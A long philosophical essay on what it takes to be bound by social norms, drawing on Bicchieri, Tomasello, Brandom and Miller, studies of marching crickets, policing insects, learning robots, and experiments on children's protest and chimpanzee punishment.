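For example, Nadia shares an office kitchen with forty other people, and the rule is that everyone washes their own mug. She would rather leave hers in the sink, but she prefers to wash it if she believes that at least 24 of the others (60 per cent) wash theirs and that at least 20 (50 per cent) think she ought to wash hers.

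| How many Nadia believes wash their mugs | How many she believes think she ought to | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | Washing her mug |
| 30 | 12 | Leaving it |
| 18 | 28 | Leaving it |
| 18 | 12 | Leaving it |

Nadia's preference depends on what she believes, not on the true numbers. If only 15 people wash their mugs and the cleaner does the rest at night, she may see a tidy kitchen, conclude that 30 people wash up, and wash hers as well. People's thresholds also differ. Her colleague Omar, whose thresholds are both 10, would wash his mug in all four situations.

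Bicchieri holds that a social norm can exist even when people don't follow it. If most people in the office had Nadia's thresholds and believed that only 18 others washed up, they would leave their dishes in the sink. The rule would still be a social norm, because enough people would be ready to follow it if their expectations changed. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving people who repaired their roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and put them under an obligation. An observer would have seen hardly anyone returning a favour, but the norm of returning favours explained why they worked at night.

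A norm can also change the problem that people face. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A selfish player most wants to defect while the other cooperates, and she defects whatever she expects the other to do. According to Bicchieri, someone who follows a norm of cooperation likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then defecting against a cooperator, and likes cooperating with a defector least. Such a player does best by doing whatever the other does, so two of them will cooperate if each is confident enough that the other will.

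To meet the definition, Nadia needs beliefs about the rule, about what her colleagues do, and about what they think she ought to do. The last belief is about other people's thoughts, and it includes the idea of "ought". A creature that could track only its neighbours' movements might copy them, but it could not be a conditional follower in Bicchieri's sense.

In other ways the definition requires less than Korsgaard does. Nadia doesn't have to examine her motives or think the rule is good. Bicchieri describes communities in which most women dislike wearing a veil and don't think women ought to wear one, but each believes the others expect her to. The beliefs don't have to be conscious either, because Bicchieri treats them as dispositions. A man who tells the truth without thinking about it may not discover that his honesty was conditional until he finds himself among habitual liars. In *Norms,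 Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), she describes many learned norms as "default rules", which people apply automatically to familiar situations until conforming becomes too burdensome.

However, Bicchieri's definition specifies when a rule is a social norm in a population, not whom the norm binds. When Nadia thinks that only 18 people wash up, she no longer prefers to wash up herself, but the 28 who think she ought to may still complain, and they may be right. A selfish newcomer with no conditional preference is in the same position as Hart's minority who reject a rule that everyone else accepts. Under the definition, enough people must have sophisticated beliefs to sustain a norm, but not everyone the norm binds needs to have them.

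It does imply that a lone individual cannot have social norms. Bicchieri imagines the last person on Earth coming across a broken chair. The chair still exists, but the norms of that person's old life don't, because norms exist only while people collectively believe in them.

### From joint goals to a group-wide "we"

Tomasello tries to explain how humans came to have such collective beliefs. He thinks roles, as the participants understand them, arise only in cooperation. If one person climbs a tree and accidentally knocks down some apples, and another picks them up, neither has a role. But if they set out to gather apples together, one is the climber and the other the gatherer. Each then has the goal that they gather apples together, and both know they share it. Tomasello calls the capacity for such goals shared intentionality.

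A joint goal creates standards for each partner's role. Both partners want whoever climbs to shake the branches properly, so the standard belongs to the role and applies to anyone who takes it. Because each needs the other and they could swap roles, they also come to respect each other as equals. Tomasello finds the beginnings of this in children of about three, who protest when a partner neglects her part.

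His account of human evolution, which he calls speculative, has two steps. First, early humans began to form joint goals with particular partners, perhaps because competition for food forced them to hunt large game together. Then, from about 200,000 years ago, modern humans lived in larger groups that competed with one another, and each group became something like one big collaborative activity. Members could coordinate with strangers because everyone knew the group's practices and knew that the others knew them. People who had been answerable to particular partners became answerable to a "we" that included people they had never met.

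*Human and nonhuman norms*, a paper on comparing norms across species, separates these two kinds of "we": shared intentionality, which involves representing a joint goal, and social identity, which involves representing a more lasting group with insiders and outsiders. The climber and the gatherer could have the first kind for an afternoon without the second.

Critics doubt that cooperation requires so much thought, or that only humans share intentions. In *Collective Intentionality in Non-Human Animals*, Wilson describes two beavers building a dam, one bringing debris to the creek and the other placing it in the dam. They build the dam collectively, but Wilson distinguishes this from joint action, which requires something further to coordinate the participants so that they act together intentionally. Searle is willing to count beaver dams as products of collective intentionality, whereas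 Tomasello reserves it for humans. *Zhuangzi and collaboration in animals* questions whether even humans need the thoughts about each other's thoughts that the theory describes, since they may be able to take part in a joint activity through skill, communication and established habits.

Tomasello's account is more plausible as an explanation of how norms originated than as a test of whether an individual can be bound by them. The people in the post office all want to get to the counter, but each has her own errand, so they share a goal only in a weak sense. A foreign traveller may think of them as "they" and never as "we", but she can still learn that newcomers go to the back of the queue, and go there for that reason.

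### Roles, authority and mutual recognition

Recognising that someone occupies a role is different from recognising their authority. A prisoner of war before an enemy court may know that the man on the bench is a judge and that the guards will obey him, yet deny that he has any right to try her. Conversely, hikers lost in fog may follow the woman in their group who knows the mountain best. They take her directions as reasons to go left or right, although she holds no position that someone else could take over.

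Brandom takes from Hegel the idea that norms bind people only through mutual recognition of authority. He begins with Kant's view that a rational being is bound only by rules it acknowledges. If a person's own acknowledgment also settled what the rules required, whatever seemed right to her would be right, and the rules would not constrain her. On Brandom's reading, Hegel solves this by letting a person decide which commitments to take on, while other people hold her to them and have a say in what they involve.

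Brandom's example is the status of being a good chess player. A man can decide whom he regards as good, such as anyone who knows the legal moves, or only grandmasters. But he becomes one of them only if the players he has recognised also recognise him, by standards he has given them the authority to apply. Likewise, a man who promises to return his neighbour's ladder gives the neighbour the authority to complain if he keeps it, and the neighbour treats him as someone who can make a promise.

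This would explain why scolding the delivery cart doesn't seem enough to bind it. The customers treat the cart as answerable, but it doesn't grant them the authority to judge what it does. On this view, Hegel's master also fails by his own standards, because he demands recognition from a slave whose judgment he refuses to respect.

Mutual recognition is too strong to be a condition on every duty, though. A slaveholder who refuses to recognise the people he enslaves still wrongs them, and a thief who acknowledges nobody's authority still breaks the law. Brandom could reply that both men share mutual recognition with someone, even if only their friends, and that this makes them bound by norms in general. But then a particular duty no longer depends on recognition between the people it concerns.

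### Robots in institutional roles

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* that existing robots cannot hold institutional roles "in any deep sense" because they are "immune to institutional authority".

Miller grants that robots can do some things together. When two men lift a piano onto a truck, each does his part for an end that neither could achieve alone. Two robots could lift the piano in much the same way, adjusting to each other's movements, but they would be serving a function that people had programmed into them. Miller calls this a "joint doing" rather than a joint action. Robots that regularly moved furniture around a warehouse might even fill simple organisational roles. For Miller, an organisation is just a structure of joint actions, whereas an institution serves a collective good such as security or knowledge. Institutional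 roles include rights and duties that derive partly from that good, such as a police officer's right to arrest an offender.

Miller then contrasts authority with causal control. An officer who orders a soldier to clear a mine has a legitimate power over the soldier, who has a duty to obey. An operator who makes a robot clear the mine merely controls it. Authority implies rights and duties, and Miller holds that institutional duties depend "frequently, if not invariably" on moral ones. He argues that robots cannot have such duties because they can neither recognise moral considerations nor act for their sake. They also cannot justify their conduct to a superior, so their designers, operators and owners are accountable for it. Finally, robots cannot help to determine an institution's ends. In the Second World War, for instance, American leaders had to decide what would count as winning, and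 they could not have worked that out from earlier wars.

The word "frequently" leaves room for duties that aren't moral. A police officer's duties are plainly moral, but a timekeeper's duty to start the clocks at a chess tournament at two o'clock hardly seems to be. Miller's argument gives little reason to think that a machine without moral understanding couldn't be a timekeeper. He also limits his claims to existing robots, which he describes as restricted to specialised tasks under precise rules. That description fits agents built on language models poorly, since they can act on open-ended instructions in ordinary language.

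A machine that responds to roles is easy to build. A bank's software may release large payments only when the branch manager approves them. When a new manager takes over, the software accepts her approval and rejects her predecessor's, so it passes the test that the dog at the football match failed. Miller could reply that the software doesn't take her approval as a reason to pay, any more than a lock takes a key as a reason to open. That seems right, but it means the software lacks any thought about what it ought to do, rather than a special ability to recognise roles.

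Some researchers define artificial agents by their roles without requiring such thoughts. In the framework of Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, an institution consists of roles, actions, artifacts and norms. One norm of football is that a goalkeeper must defend her own goal, which they write as

must((goalkeeper, defend, ownGoal)).

A separate mapping connects the institution to particular agents and things. Children in a meadow might make Tom the goalkeeper and two trees the goalposts, and a robot tournament could use the same institution with a robot in goal. The mapping is close to Searle's formula, since the trees count as goalposts in this game. But the children establish the mapping by accepting it, whereas an engineer can make a robot the goalkeeper even if the robot has no concept of an institution. Engineers can then assess the robot's conduct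 by the norms for goalkeepers and plan its behaviour to follow them, but the assignment alone doesn't give the robot a duty.

Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, define social agents based on large language models as agents that enact roles. They argue that a label such as "caregiver" is too abstract to guide an agent, because it doesn't specify how to interpret a situation or resolve conflicting demands. They propose giving the agent a persona description instead. The agent's values, responsibilities and boundaries would stay stable in this description, while other parts would change with its circumstances and relationships. They don't think the description is enough for social agency, and want designers to add norms, commitments and memory. The proposal is conceptual, and they offer no experiments to support it.

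A system can enact a role without holding it. An actor can play a judge convincingly without having the power to send anyone to prison, and a real judge has that power even if he does the job badly. A persona description might make a program behave like a caregiver, but on Searle's theory the program holds that role only if people accept it as a caregiver.

People do sometimes accept machines in this way. Many tennis tournaments have replaced line judges with electronic systems, and the system's signal that a ball is out counts as settling the point. The machine has acquired a line judge's power to make calls, but not obviously the duty to make them correctly. Players who think it has made a mistake complain to the umpire or the organisers.

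## Why reactive systems and swarms are said to fall short

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. It responds to the present temperature through a fixed mechanism and has no model of the house or the people in it. Philosophers often use such reactive systems as examples of things that norms cannot bind. Swarms are a less simple case because their members may be nearly as limited as thermostats, yet together produce order that seems to follow rules.

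### Thermostats and parrots

Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, begins with a piece of iron that rusts in some surroundings and not in others. The iron has what he calls a "reliable differential responsive disposition", a tendency to respond in one way to one kind of stimulus and differently to others. Thermostats and land mines also have such dispositions, as do a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red and a person who reports colours. We can describe all these dispositions in the language of physics, without mentioning concepts or reasons.

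Brandom then distinguishes sentience, which is awareness of one's surroundings, from sapience, which also involves applying concepts to them. A parrot is sentient and a thermostat isn't. But Sellars, whose view Brandom is explaining, thought sapience was what mattered for judgement, and the parrot lacks it as much as the thermostat does, since it treats nothing as following from the noise it makes. A colour-blind shopkeeper could still use the parrot as she uses a thermometer, but she would be the one making the judgement.

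Sellars illustrated the difference with a story about John, who sells ties. John can tell green from blue until the shop installs electric lights, and then he keeps calling blue ties green. He still feels inclined to say "green", but he learns to say "It looks green" instead. On Sellars's analysis, John thereby expresses his inclination without endorsing the claim that the tie is green. The parrot would go on saying "green". Similarly, a thermostat above a radiator will turn the heating off while the rest of the room is cold. Someone who knew where it hung would discount the reading, but the thermostat has no other information to check it against.

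For Sellars, grasping a concept is mastering the use of a word, so a creature without language makes no judgements at all. The story about John doesn't require a conclusion this strong. Gonzalez-Cabrera's rat has no words, but it stops pressing the lever once the food has made it ill, so one thing it has learned can override another. The thermostat meets neither standard. The parrot's case is less clear. A real parrot presumably does many things besides repeating a phrase, and whether any of them counts as judgement depends on whether one accepts Sellars's theory of concepts.

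### How a swarm keeps its order

When researchers put many locusts in a ring-shaped arena, the insects face in all directions at first but eventually all march the same way round. *A Locust-Inspired Model of Collective Marching on Rings* describes this experiment and reproduces the effect with simulated agents. The locusts may end up marching clockwise or anticlockwise, and none of them chooses the direction for the group.

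Such order comes from individuals responding to their neighbours and immediate surroundings. Each ant in a colony, for example, acts on what it can sense locally. Control is spread over the whole colony, which has no "brain" ant, as Winfield (2017) writes in *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*

Mormon crickets, large flightless insects of western North America, keep order more violently. They march in bands that can contain several million insects, stretch for more than 10 kilometres and cover up to 2 kilometres a day. The marchers are short of protein and salt, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service, and other crickets are rich in both. If a cricket slows down, the one behind may bite it. The slower cricket moves on to escape and comes up behind the next one, which then has to keep moving too.

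Bazazi, Ioannou and colleagues (2010) tested what happens to a cricket that stops in *The Social Context of Cannibalism in Migratory Bands of the Mormon Cricket*. They glued 96 crickets to small wooden blocks and hid the blocks under soil in the path of two bands in Utah. They ran 24 trials, each with four crickets facing different ways, and analysed five minutes of film from each. Passing crickets stopped within an antenna's length of a glued one 2,056 times. They attacked in 1,258 of these encounters, or 61 per cent, and bit the glued cricket in 734. In the other attacks, the glued cricket kicked its attacker away. On average, each glued cricket suffered nearly eight successful attacks in five minutes.

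Nearly every member of the band therefore conforms to a pattern, and a member that departs from it suffers badly. The people in the post office also keep to a pattern and make trouble for those who depart from it, though they are gentler.

### What a cricket would need to know

It is unclear whether a marching insect represents anything. Traditional models treat the members of a swarm as particles that line up with their neighbours. In *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*, Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues tested this on desert locusts in the field, in the laboratory and in virtual reality, and found that the locusts do not explicitly align with their neighbours. According to the Max Planck Society's *Rewriting the rules of locust swarms*, the locusts responded to coherent visual motion almost regardless of crowding. The team concluded that it had to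 model them as "cognitive agents" that process their surroundings and decide where to go next. In *Visual processing and collective motion-related decision-making in desert locusts*, Bleichman, Yadav and Ayali (2023) showed moving dots to tethered locusts walking on a trackball. Their results suggest that locusts can distinguish speeds and degrees of coherence and filter out irrelevant motion.

In other models, a group forms because each animal has an internal representation of space. In *Allocentric flocking*, simulated animals form coherent groups when they represent directions independently of the way they are facing, but not when they represent directions only relative to their own bodies. So a locust that marches after dots on a screen may have mistaken them for other locusts, just as the visitor to the post office mistook people sheltering from the rain for a queue. If Mormon crickets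 are similar, they may have states with simple contents. But an animal can represent where the others are going without representing where it ought to go, and none of these results gives us a reason to think that insects do the second.

Some evidence counts against the idea that marching insects recognise their own deviations. Bazazi and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study in which researchers cut nerves in locusts' abdomens to reduce sensation and blocked their view to the rear. The locusts marched less and ate one another more. If a locust kept track of whether it was marching and treated stopping as a mistake, it would presumably have kept going without these cues. Locusts seem to march because the insect behind touches or approaches them.

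The attackers do not seem to recognise deviations either. In the Utah experiment, they were more likely to approach and attack a cricket that was side-on to the march than one facing along it or straight against it. If they had been punishing departures from the march, the cricket facing backwards should have fared worst. They were also more likely to attack a cricket that others had already surrounded, perhaps because a crowd signals food. And they bit crickets that could not have moved, whereas people enforcing a norm usually excuse someone who could not comply, such as a person who faints in a queue and fails to move up.

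Finally, nothing suggests that the crickets recognise roles. As with the injured referee, we can imagine replacing the straggler, this time with a dish of food. The journalist Charles Choi reports that when researchers put food out, the crickets clearly preferred meals high in protein and salt. They seem to treat a neighbour that has stopped as another such meal.

### Norms without norm-followers

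*Human and nonhuman norms*, by the philosophers Kristin Andrews, Simon Fitzpatrick and Evan Westra, still counts the crickets as having norms, because it defines a norm broadly as a pattern of conformity that a community maintains through rewards or sanctions. The paper calls such a pattern a "normative regularity" and the use of these incentives "social maintenance". Conformity here means only that the behaviour is common, and the rewards can be as informal as inclusion or a rise in status. The definition excludes a behaviour such as everyone drinking a lot of water on a hot day, because the heat explains it. The three philosophers say they made the definition permissive on purpose.

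They have a good argument for starting with such a broad definition. Most researchers define social norms by the mental processes that produce them and then look for those processes in animals, but they disagree about which processes produce norms in humans. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, mention theories based on reinforcement learning, shared intentionality and reducing prediction errors, among others. Each may be right about some human norms. For example, people keep a certain distance from strangers, though few have ever put the rule into words. If we build one of these theories into the definition of a norm, we assume an answer to the question the research was supposed to settle. It would be better to identify the patterns by observation, find out what sustains each one, and narrow the definition later if the evidence supports it. Westra,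 Fitzpatrick and colleagues, in *In search of animal normativity*, offer such a framework for studying other species.

This is a sensible way to organise research, and it doesn't commit anyone to the view that crickets follow rules. Andrews and her co-authors distinguish normative regularities, which belong to groups, from "norm psychology", the processes that lead individuals to take part in them. They rank rule-following on five levels. The highest involves rules that people state and discuss. The crickets are on the lowest, where a pattern emerges from shared biology with very little mental representation. So they largely agree with the sceptics about what goes on in a cricket, but they hold that a group can have a norm that guides none of its members.

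Even on the broad definition, it is unclear how far the crickets maintain the march. *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* also holds that compliance and enforcement are enough for the simplest kind of normativity, but only if individuals comply *because* of the enforcement. Mormon crickets also march because they use up the food where they are, and because predators often kill those that leave the band. *Loss of safety in numbers and a novel driver of mass migration*, a radio-tracking study in Utah, found that wasps preyed heavily on the band itself and proposed this as a further cause of migration. To the extent that the crickets march to escape wasps or find food, their march, like drinking water on a hot day, is not a response to enforcement.

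### Police in the hive

Powell (2023), in *Social norms and superorganisms*, sets a stricter standard for group norms, but it still requires no particular mental states. The norms must be enforced by the community, or by members who specialise in enforcement, rather than by one individual with a grievance. Enforcement must not depend on the enforcer's own interests, on rank or on kinship with the offender. Powell argues that social insects are the best case of such norms outside our own species.

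In many species of ant, bee and wasp, workers can lay eggs. While a fertile queen is present, other workers destroy these eggs and attack the workers that laid them. This policing can be 99 per cent effective, and according to Powell it does not depend on the offender's rank or relatedness. Workers also control what larvae eat, so that most become workers, and they kill surplus queens. In some ant colonies without a queen, an ant that feigns a higher status may be sprayed with a secretion that marks it as an offender, and low-ranking workers then attack it.

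The two standards give different results for several animals that Powell and others discuss. One example is cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer the client's mucus. If a female bites a client to eat its mucus, the client may leave, and her male partner chases her.

| Behaviour | Do others maintain the pattern? | Does it meet Powell's standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Mormon crickets eat those that stop | Yes, at least in part | Apparently not, since each attacker gets a meal |
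| Some lions leave the effort to the rest of the pride | No, the others do not retaliate | No |
| A male cleaner fish chases a female that bites a client | Yes | No, since he acts alone and probably benefits |
| Worker bees destroy other workers' eggs | Yes | Yes, on Powell's account |

Powell defends the comparison between insects and people with an analogy to eyes. Camera-like eyes have evolved more than a dozen times, in animals as different as vertebrates, spiders and jellyfish. A biologist who defined eyes by the anatomy of vertebrates would have to say that octopuses have none, and would overlook the problem that all these eyes solve. Powell thinks norms also solve a common problem, that individuals in a highly cooperative group can profit at the group's expense. Humans solve it with language and culture, and insects with chemical signals and fixed patterns of action. Powell suggests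 the term "functional social norms" for those who would rather keep "norm" for the human kind.

The bees may be less impartial than Powell suggests. A 1988 model by the biologist Francis Ratnieks showed that genes for policing can spread without benefiting the colony, provided that workers are more closely related to the queen's offspring than to other workers' sons. Powell replies that many queens mate with several males, which makes relatedness too uneven to explain the behaviour. But multiple mating is what meets the model's condition, because it makes most of a worker's sisters half-sisters. Their sons are related to her by only about an eighth, whereas the queen's sons are related to her by a quarter. Powell has a better reply in termites, which also police one another but have a different system of inheritance. Ratnieks's model doesn't imply that a bee calculates its genetic interests,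 but it does weaken the contrast with the crickets, whose attacks also benefit the attacker.

Powell says insects probably have no conception of the norms they follow. Punishment may teach them something, because workers caught laying eggs are often injured or demoted rather than killed, and this could deter them from laying again. Some also try to evade policing. But an insect that lays only where nobody will find its eggs is at best like Holmes's bad man, who is guided only by the penalty and not by the law itself.

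It is also doubtful that the police treat the egg-layers as answerable to a norm. The police respond to chemical cues, so they would presumably attack an ant that had laid no eggs if it were sprayed with those chemicals by mistake, and the ant could not explain the mistake to them. A thermostat similarly corrects a cold room without holding the room responsible.

### Rules for ants

Do individual ants ever follow rules? Lorini, Grasso and Loi (2024), in *Are ants not only ‘social insects’, but also ‘nomic insects’?*, think it plausible that they do ("nomic" comes from the Greek for "norm"). Among their examples are the leafcutter ants that carry pieces of leaf home along trails. On a wide trail, outbound and returning ants pass in no particular order. On a narrow one, where there could be a jam, they pass in alternating groups. Biologists have reproduced this traffic in a model with three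 priority rules:

- An ant without a load does not try to overtake one with a load.
- An outbound ant gives way to a returning ant with a load, and sometimes to unladen ants following it.
- A returning ant without a load gives way to an outbound ant, unless that ant is already waiting because of a laden one.

Fire ants seem to use equally simple rules when they build a raft from their own bodies during a flood. An ant stays still if others are on top of it, while an ant on top wanders at random until it reaches a free space next to ants that are not moving, then stops and links up with them. Researchers used these rules to predict accurately how fast a raft would grow.

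Success of this sort doesn't show that the ants follow the rules. Lorini and colleagues acknowledge this, using the primatologist Frans de Waal's distinction between descriptive rules, which summarise what animals do, and prescriptive rules, which they can violate. The traffic model treats the ants as self-propelled particles, and particles don't follow prescriptive rules. If an ant overtook a loaded one, the biologists would have a reason to revise their model, as von Wright's physicist revises a law of nature. Lorini and colleagues describe no penalty for such an ant, so the apparent rule has no obvious enforcement. In the crickets' case, there is no obvious rule for the apparent enforcement to uphold.

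Nest repair is a better candidate, because it involves correction. Ants immediately start to mend a damaged nest, as a spider may mend its web. De Waal thinks such animals have a "template" of how the structure ought to look and act to make the structure match it. A template would be simpler than a rule, because it need not have the form of a sentence. But the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson maintain that no single ant has a model of the whole nest. Lorini and colleagues therefore suggest that an ant may have only small-scale models, such as one of level ground, and notice when a spot doesn't match.

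Ants may follow rules in the full sense, be guided only by templates, or have no sense of how things ought to be. The philosopher Martin Kusch favours the last possibility, arguing that we have no idea how ants could acquire the concepts "correct" and "incorrect", which people acquire through teaching, justification and argument. His requirement is too demanding if Ginsborg is right that a child can find "42" appropriate without a rule to justify it. But the template view as it stands demands too little, because a thermostat also has a setting and acts to remove any difference from it.

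Andrews and Westra have suggested that the missing element might be a feeling of wrongness when an animal detects a mismatch. Such a feeling would distinguish an ant from a thermostat, and it would resemble the surprise of Ginsborg's child. But an ant's repairs to its nest are poor evidence of the feeling, since an ant that simply responded to holes by filling them would behave the same way. Even an ant that felt something was wrong with the nest would only be judging the state of the soil, and to follow a social norm it would have to make a similar judgement about what it or another ant had done.

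### The colony as a whole

Perhaps norms could bind a whole colony rather than its individual members. *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return* (Boomsma and Gawne, 2018) reports that the biologist William Morton Wheeler proposed more than a century ago that some insect colonies are superorganisms. In these colonies, the insects that reproduce and those that nurse the young have different bodies, much as an animal has reproductive cells and other cells. Such a colony might have states that none of its members has. For example, Deborah Gordon found that a forager ant is more likely to leave the nest if it repeatedly meets returning patrollers. The colony thereby adjusts its foraging to what the patrollers encountered, although no ant has surveyed the situation. Such a colony could conceivably meet List's conditions for an intentional agent, as he thinks companies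 do.

A system bound by norms also needs a norm that applies to it. The rule against laying eggs, if it is one, applies to workers and not to colonies. Binding the colony would require a standard for how colonies should behave, and other colonies don't appear to hold it to any. Companies, by contrast, answer to courts, customers and other companies.

Powell's theory creates another difficulty for this proposal. An animal's immune system destroys cancerous cells, which multiply at the body's expense, but nobody thinks a cancerous cell has broken a norm. Powell accepts that what looks normative within a group looks like routine maintenance within an organism. In species whose workers have lost their reproductive organs, the conflict over eggs has disappeared, and so has the norm. So the more a colony resembles a single agent, the less its policing resembles norm enforcement.

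### Robot swarms and learned conventions

Robot swarms are usually less social than insects. Winfield describes a flock of e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots that can do little individually except avoid obstacles. They move together, but if one strays, the others do nothing about it. Their flocking is therefore not even a normative regularity, unlike the crickets' march. An engineer could easily change this by programming the robots to ram any robot that falls behind. The swarm would then meet the broad definition, although its robots would understand no more than before.

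Other robots can learn, such as the e-pucks Winfield mentions, which learned by trial and error to reach a goal and occasionally left their own arena to watch and imitate another robot. Imitation can make a whole population behave alike, but it isn't social maintenance unless other members reward those that conform or penalise those that don't.

Reinforcement can also produce a convention from nothing. Imagine twenty delivery robots in a hospital whose corridors are just wide enough for two. Whenever two robots meet, each moves to its own left or its own right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and each receives a reward of 1. Otherwise they block each other and receive 0. Each robot stores one value *V* for left and another for right, both starting at 0. After each meeting it updates the value of the side it chose:

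new *V* = *V* + 0.1 × (reward − *V*).

The value for right is 0.1 after one successful pass on the right, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten. If the robots usually choose the side with the higher value, a few lucky meetings early on can lead the whole group to favour one side. The robots in one hospital may all end up keeping right and those in another keeping left, like the locusts in the ring.

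*Human and nonhuman norms* places this kind of learning, which psychologists call model-free, on the second level of rule-following, one above the crickets. The robots do store information about the pattern, but the value of 0.65 reflects only how well keeping right has worked so far. If a robot keeps right and finds its way blocked, it lowers the value to about 0.59, whether another robot was on the wrong side or somebody had left a box in the corridor. A nurse would treat the two cases differently, moving the box but perhaps complaining about the robot.

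The engineers could add a penalty of one point each time a robot is detected on the wrong side by another robot. This would make the convention a normative regularity, and the robots would learn to keep right sooner. It would not make them treat the left as wrong, because the penalty is counted in the same total as the reward for the box. To treat the left as wrong, a robot would have to represent what the others expect of it separately from what it gains by conforming. It could then move to the left to let a stretcher through and still register that it was going against what the others expected.

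## Evidence from young children and other animals

Most adults have beliefs, can reflect on their motives and recognise dozens of roles, so watching them follow norms can't show which of these capacities are necessary. Small children and other animals have some of these capacities and seem to lack others. If a two-year-old objects to a broken rule long before she can examine her own motives, that counts against the Kantian requirement. But neither toddlers nor chimpanzees can explain what they object to, so researchers have to infer it from their behaviour.

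### Playing a game wrongly

The best-known experiments are in *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008), a paper that shares its title with Korsgaard's lectures. The researchers taught German children new games. In one game, an adult fitted two pieces of wood together to make a bat, pushed a block across a board into a gutter, and called this "daxing". She also tipped the board so that the block slid in by itself, and treated this as a mistake. After the child's turn, a puppet called Max said he was going to dax and tipped the board.

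In the control condition, the adult presented pushing and tipping as two things one could do. Max said only that he was going to show the child something, and then tipped the board. The children saw the same action in both conditions, but it was a mistake in only one.

Each of 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds did two tasks in each condition. The researchers counted objections in normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", as normative protest. They counted commands such as "Take the stick!" as imperative protest, which might express only the child's own preference. The three-year-olds made significantly more normative protests when tipping was a mistake. The two-year-olds did not, but both age groups made more protests in total in that condition. A child who simply preferred pushing would presumably have objected to tipping in the control condition too.

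In a second experiment, another 24 three-year-olds learned a game in which a block with a red half and a blue half served as a die. A player could put a block into a hole in a wall only when the die showed blue. Max announced either that he would dax (play the game) too or that he would rather build, then ignored the game and built something with the blocks. The children objected far more when he had said he would dax. Twenty-four two-year-olds who played a simpler version showed the same pattern, but they made too few normative protests to analyse separately.

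The two-coloured block these children used had a status function in Searle's sense, since it counts as a die only in the game. The children probably didn't know that it was a status function. Rakoczy and colleagues point out that young children tend to fail questions about whether conventions could have been different, such as whether cows could have been called horses. A three-year-old may know the rules of daxing without realising that people could have made different ones.

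### What the children may have meant

In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) list other things the children might have objected to. In both experiments Max said he would dax and then did something else, so the children may have been correcting a false statement. Even 16-month-olds show irritation when an adult calls a familiar object by the wrong name. The children in the experiments may also have thought that Max was disobeying the adult, or that he didn't know how to dax and needed help.

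A study by Tunçgenç and colleagues (2013), which Brandl and colleagues discuss, makes the last possibility harder to dismiss. A puppet with its hands tied tried to dax, failed, performed the wrong action and declared that it had daxed. Two- and three-year-olds offered it more help than they offered a puppet that could have done the right thing, but directed just as much "normative protest" at it. Perhaps they were objecting to the puppet's claim and not to something it couldn't help. It would help to know whether they protested before or after the claim.

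Other experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt and colleagues (2011) had an adult perform a new action without naming it or saying how it should be done. She acted as if she either recognised the activity or was making it up. When a puppet then did it differently, children objected more if the adult had seemed to recognise the activity, although the puppet had not contradicted itself.

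In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half chose the items they wanted for a pretend tea party and then heard someone recommend others. They gave up their own choice more often when the speaker described what the group always does than when the speaker described a personal preference. This was true whether the speaker was an adult or a child, which counts against the idea that children merely obey adults. They conformed to the norm only 28 per cent of the time, but doing so meant giving up something they wanted.

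In a third experiment, by Vaish and colleagues, three-year-olds protested more when a puppet tore up another puppet's drawing than when it tore up a blank sheet. The children had not learned any game, and the puppet did what it had said it would do. They might have been upset for the victim rather than concerned about a rule, but sympathy can't explain the objections to Max, who harmed nobody. No single alternative explanation fits all the experiments, so it is reasonable to conclude that three-year-olds treat some conduct as incorrect, though the case for two-year-olds is weaker.

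In *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, the philosopher Ingar Brinck accepts that children learn the rules of such games but argues that these rules are not social norms. They define an activity, whereas the norms of children's everyday play are flexible and open to negotiation. This is a good reason not to treat daxing as a model of every norm. But the children told Max how to play this game instead of simply concluding that he was playing a different one, and Brandl and colleagues note that some physically stopped him.

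### Rule-breakers in eight societies

Almost all of this research was on middle-class children in Europe and North America. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues tested 376 children aged five to eight from eight societies. Three groups lived in cities in Argentina, Germany and India, and the other five in rural parts of Namibia, Kenya, Bolivia and Argentina.

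The children learned a block-sorting game from a video of a native speaker. Half learned to sort by shape and half by colour, and nobody told them there were two versions. One child then watched another play. Observers intervened about three and a half times as often when the player had learned the other rule as when both had learned the same one. This difference appeared in every society, though it was least certain in Leipzig. Every observer first watched a player who had learned the same rule, so some of the increase may have come from growing confidence.

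The Haiǁom children of Namibia intervened most and the Leipzig children least, although the researchers had expected the weakest enforcement among the Haiǁom, who until recently were nomadic hunter-gatherers. Children in the five rural societies also used many more commands than statements of the rule, whereas children in the cities used both about equally. Researchers who counted only statements like "It does not go like this" would therefore underestimate how much rural children, and perhaps two-year-olds, enforce rules.

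### Chimpanzees and stolen food

Katrin Riedl and colleagues (2012) tested whether chimpanzees punish thieves. The study involved 13 chimpanzees, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Crime, punishment and chimpanzees* (2012). When one chimpanzee took another's food, the victim or a bystander could make the food drop out of the thief's reach. Chimpanzees did this when the food was their own. National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged* reports that they never did it for another victim, even a close relative. Riedl concluded that chimpanzees do not engage in third-party punishment, meaning punishment by someone the offence did not affect.

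Andrews (2020), in *Naïve Normativity*, offers two other explanations. The bystanders might have feared retaliation, or they might not have thought that the thief had done anything wrong. The first is not very convincing, because the victims punished thieves despite the same risk. The second is more serious, because the experiment assumes that chimpanzees have a norm against taking food. If they don't, there was no violation for the bystanders to punish.

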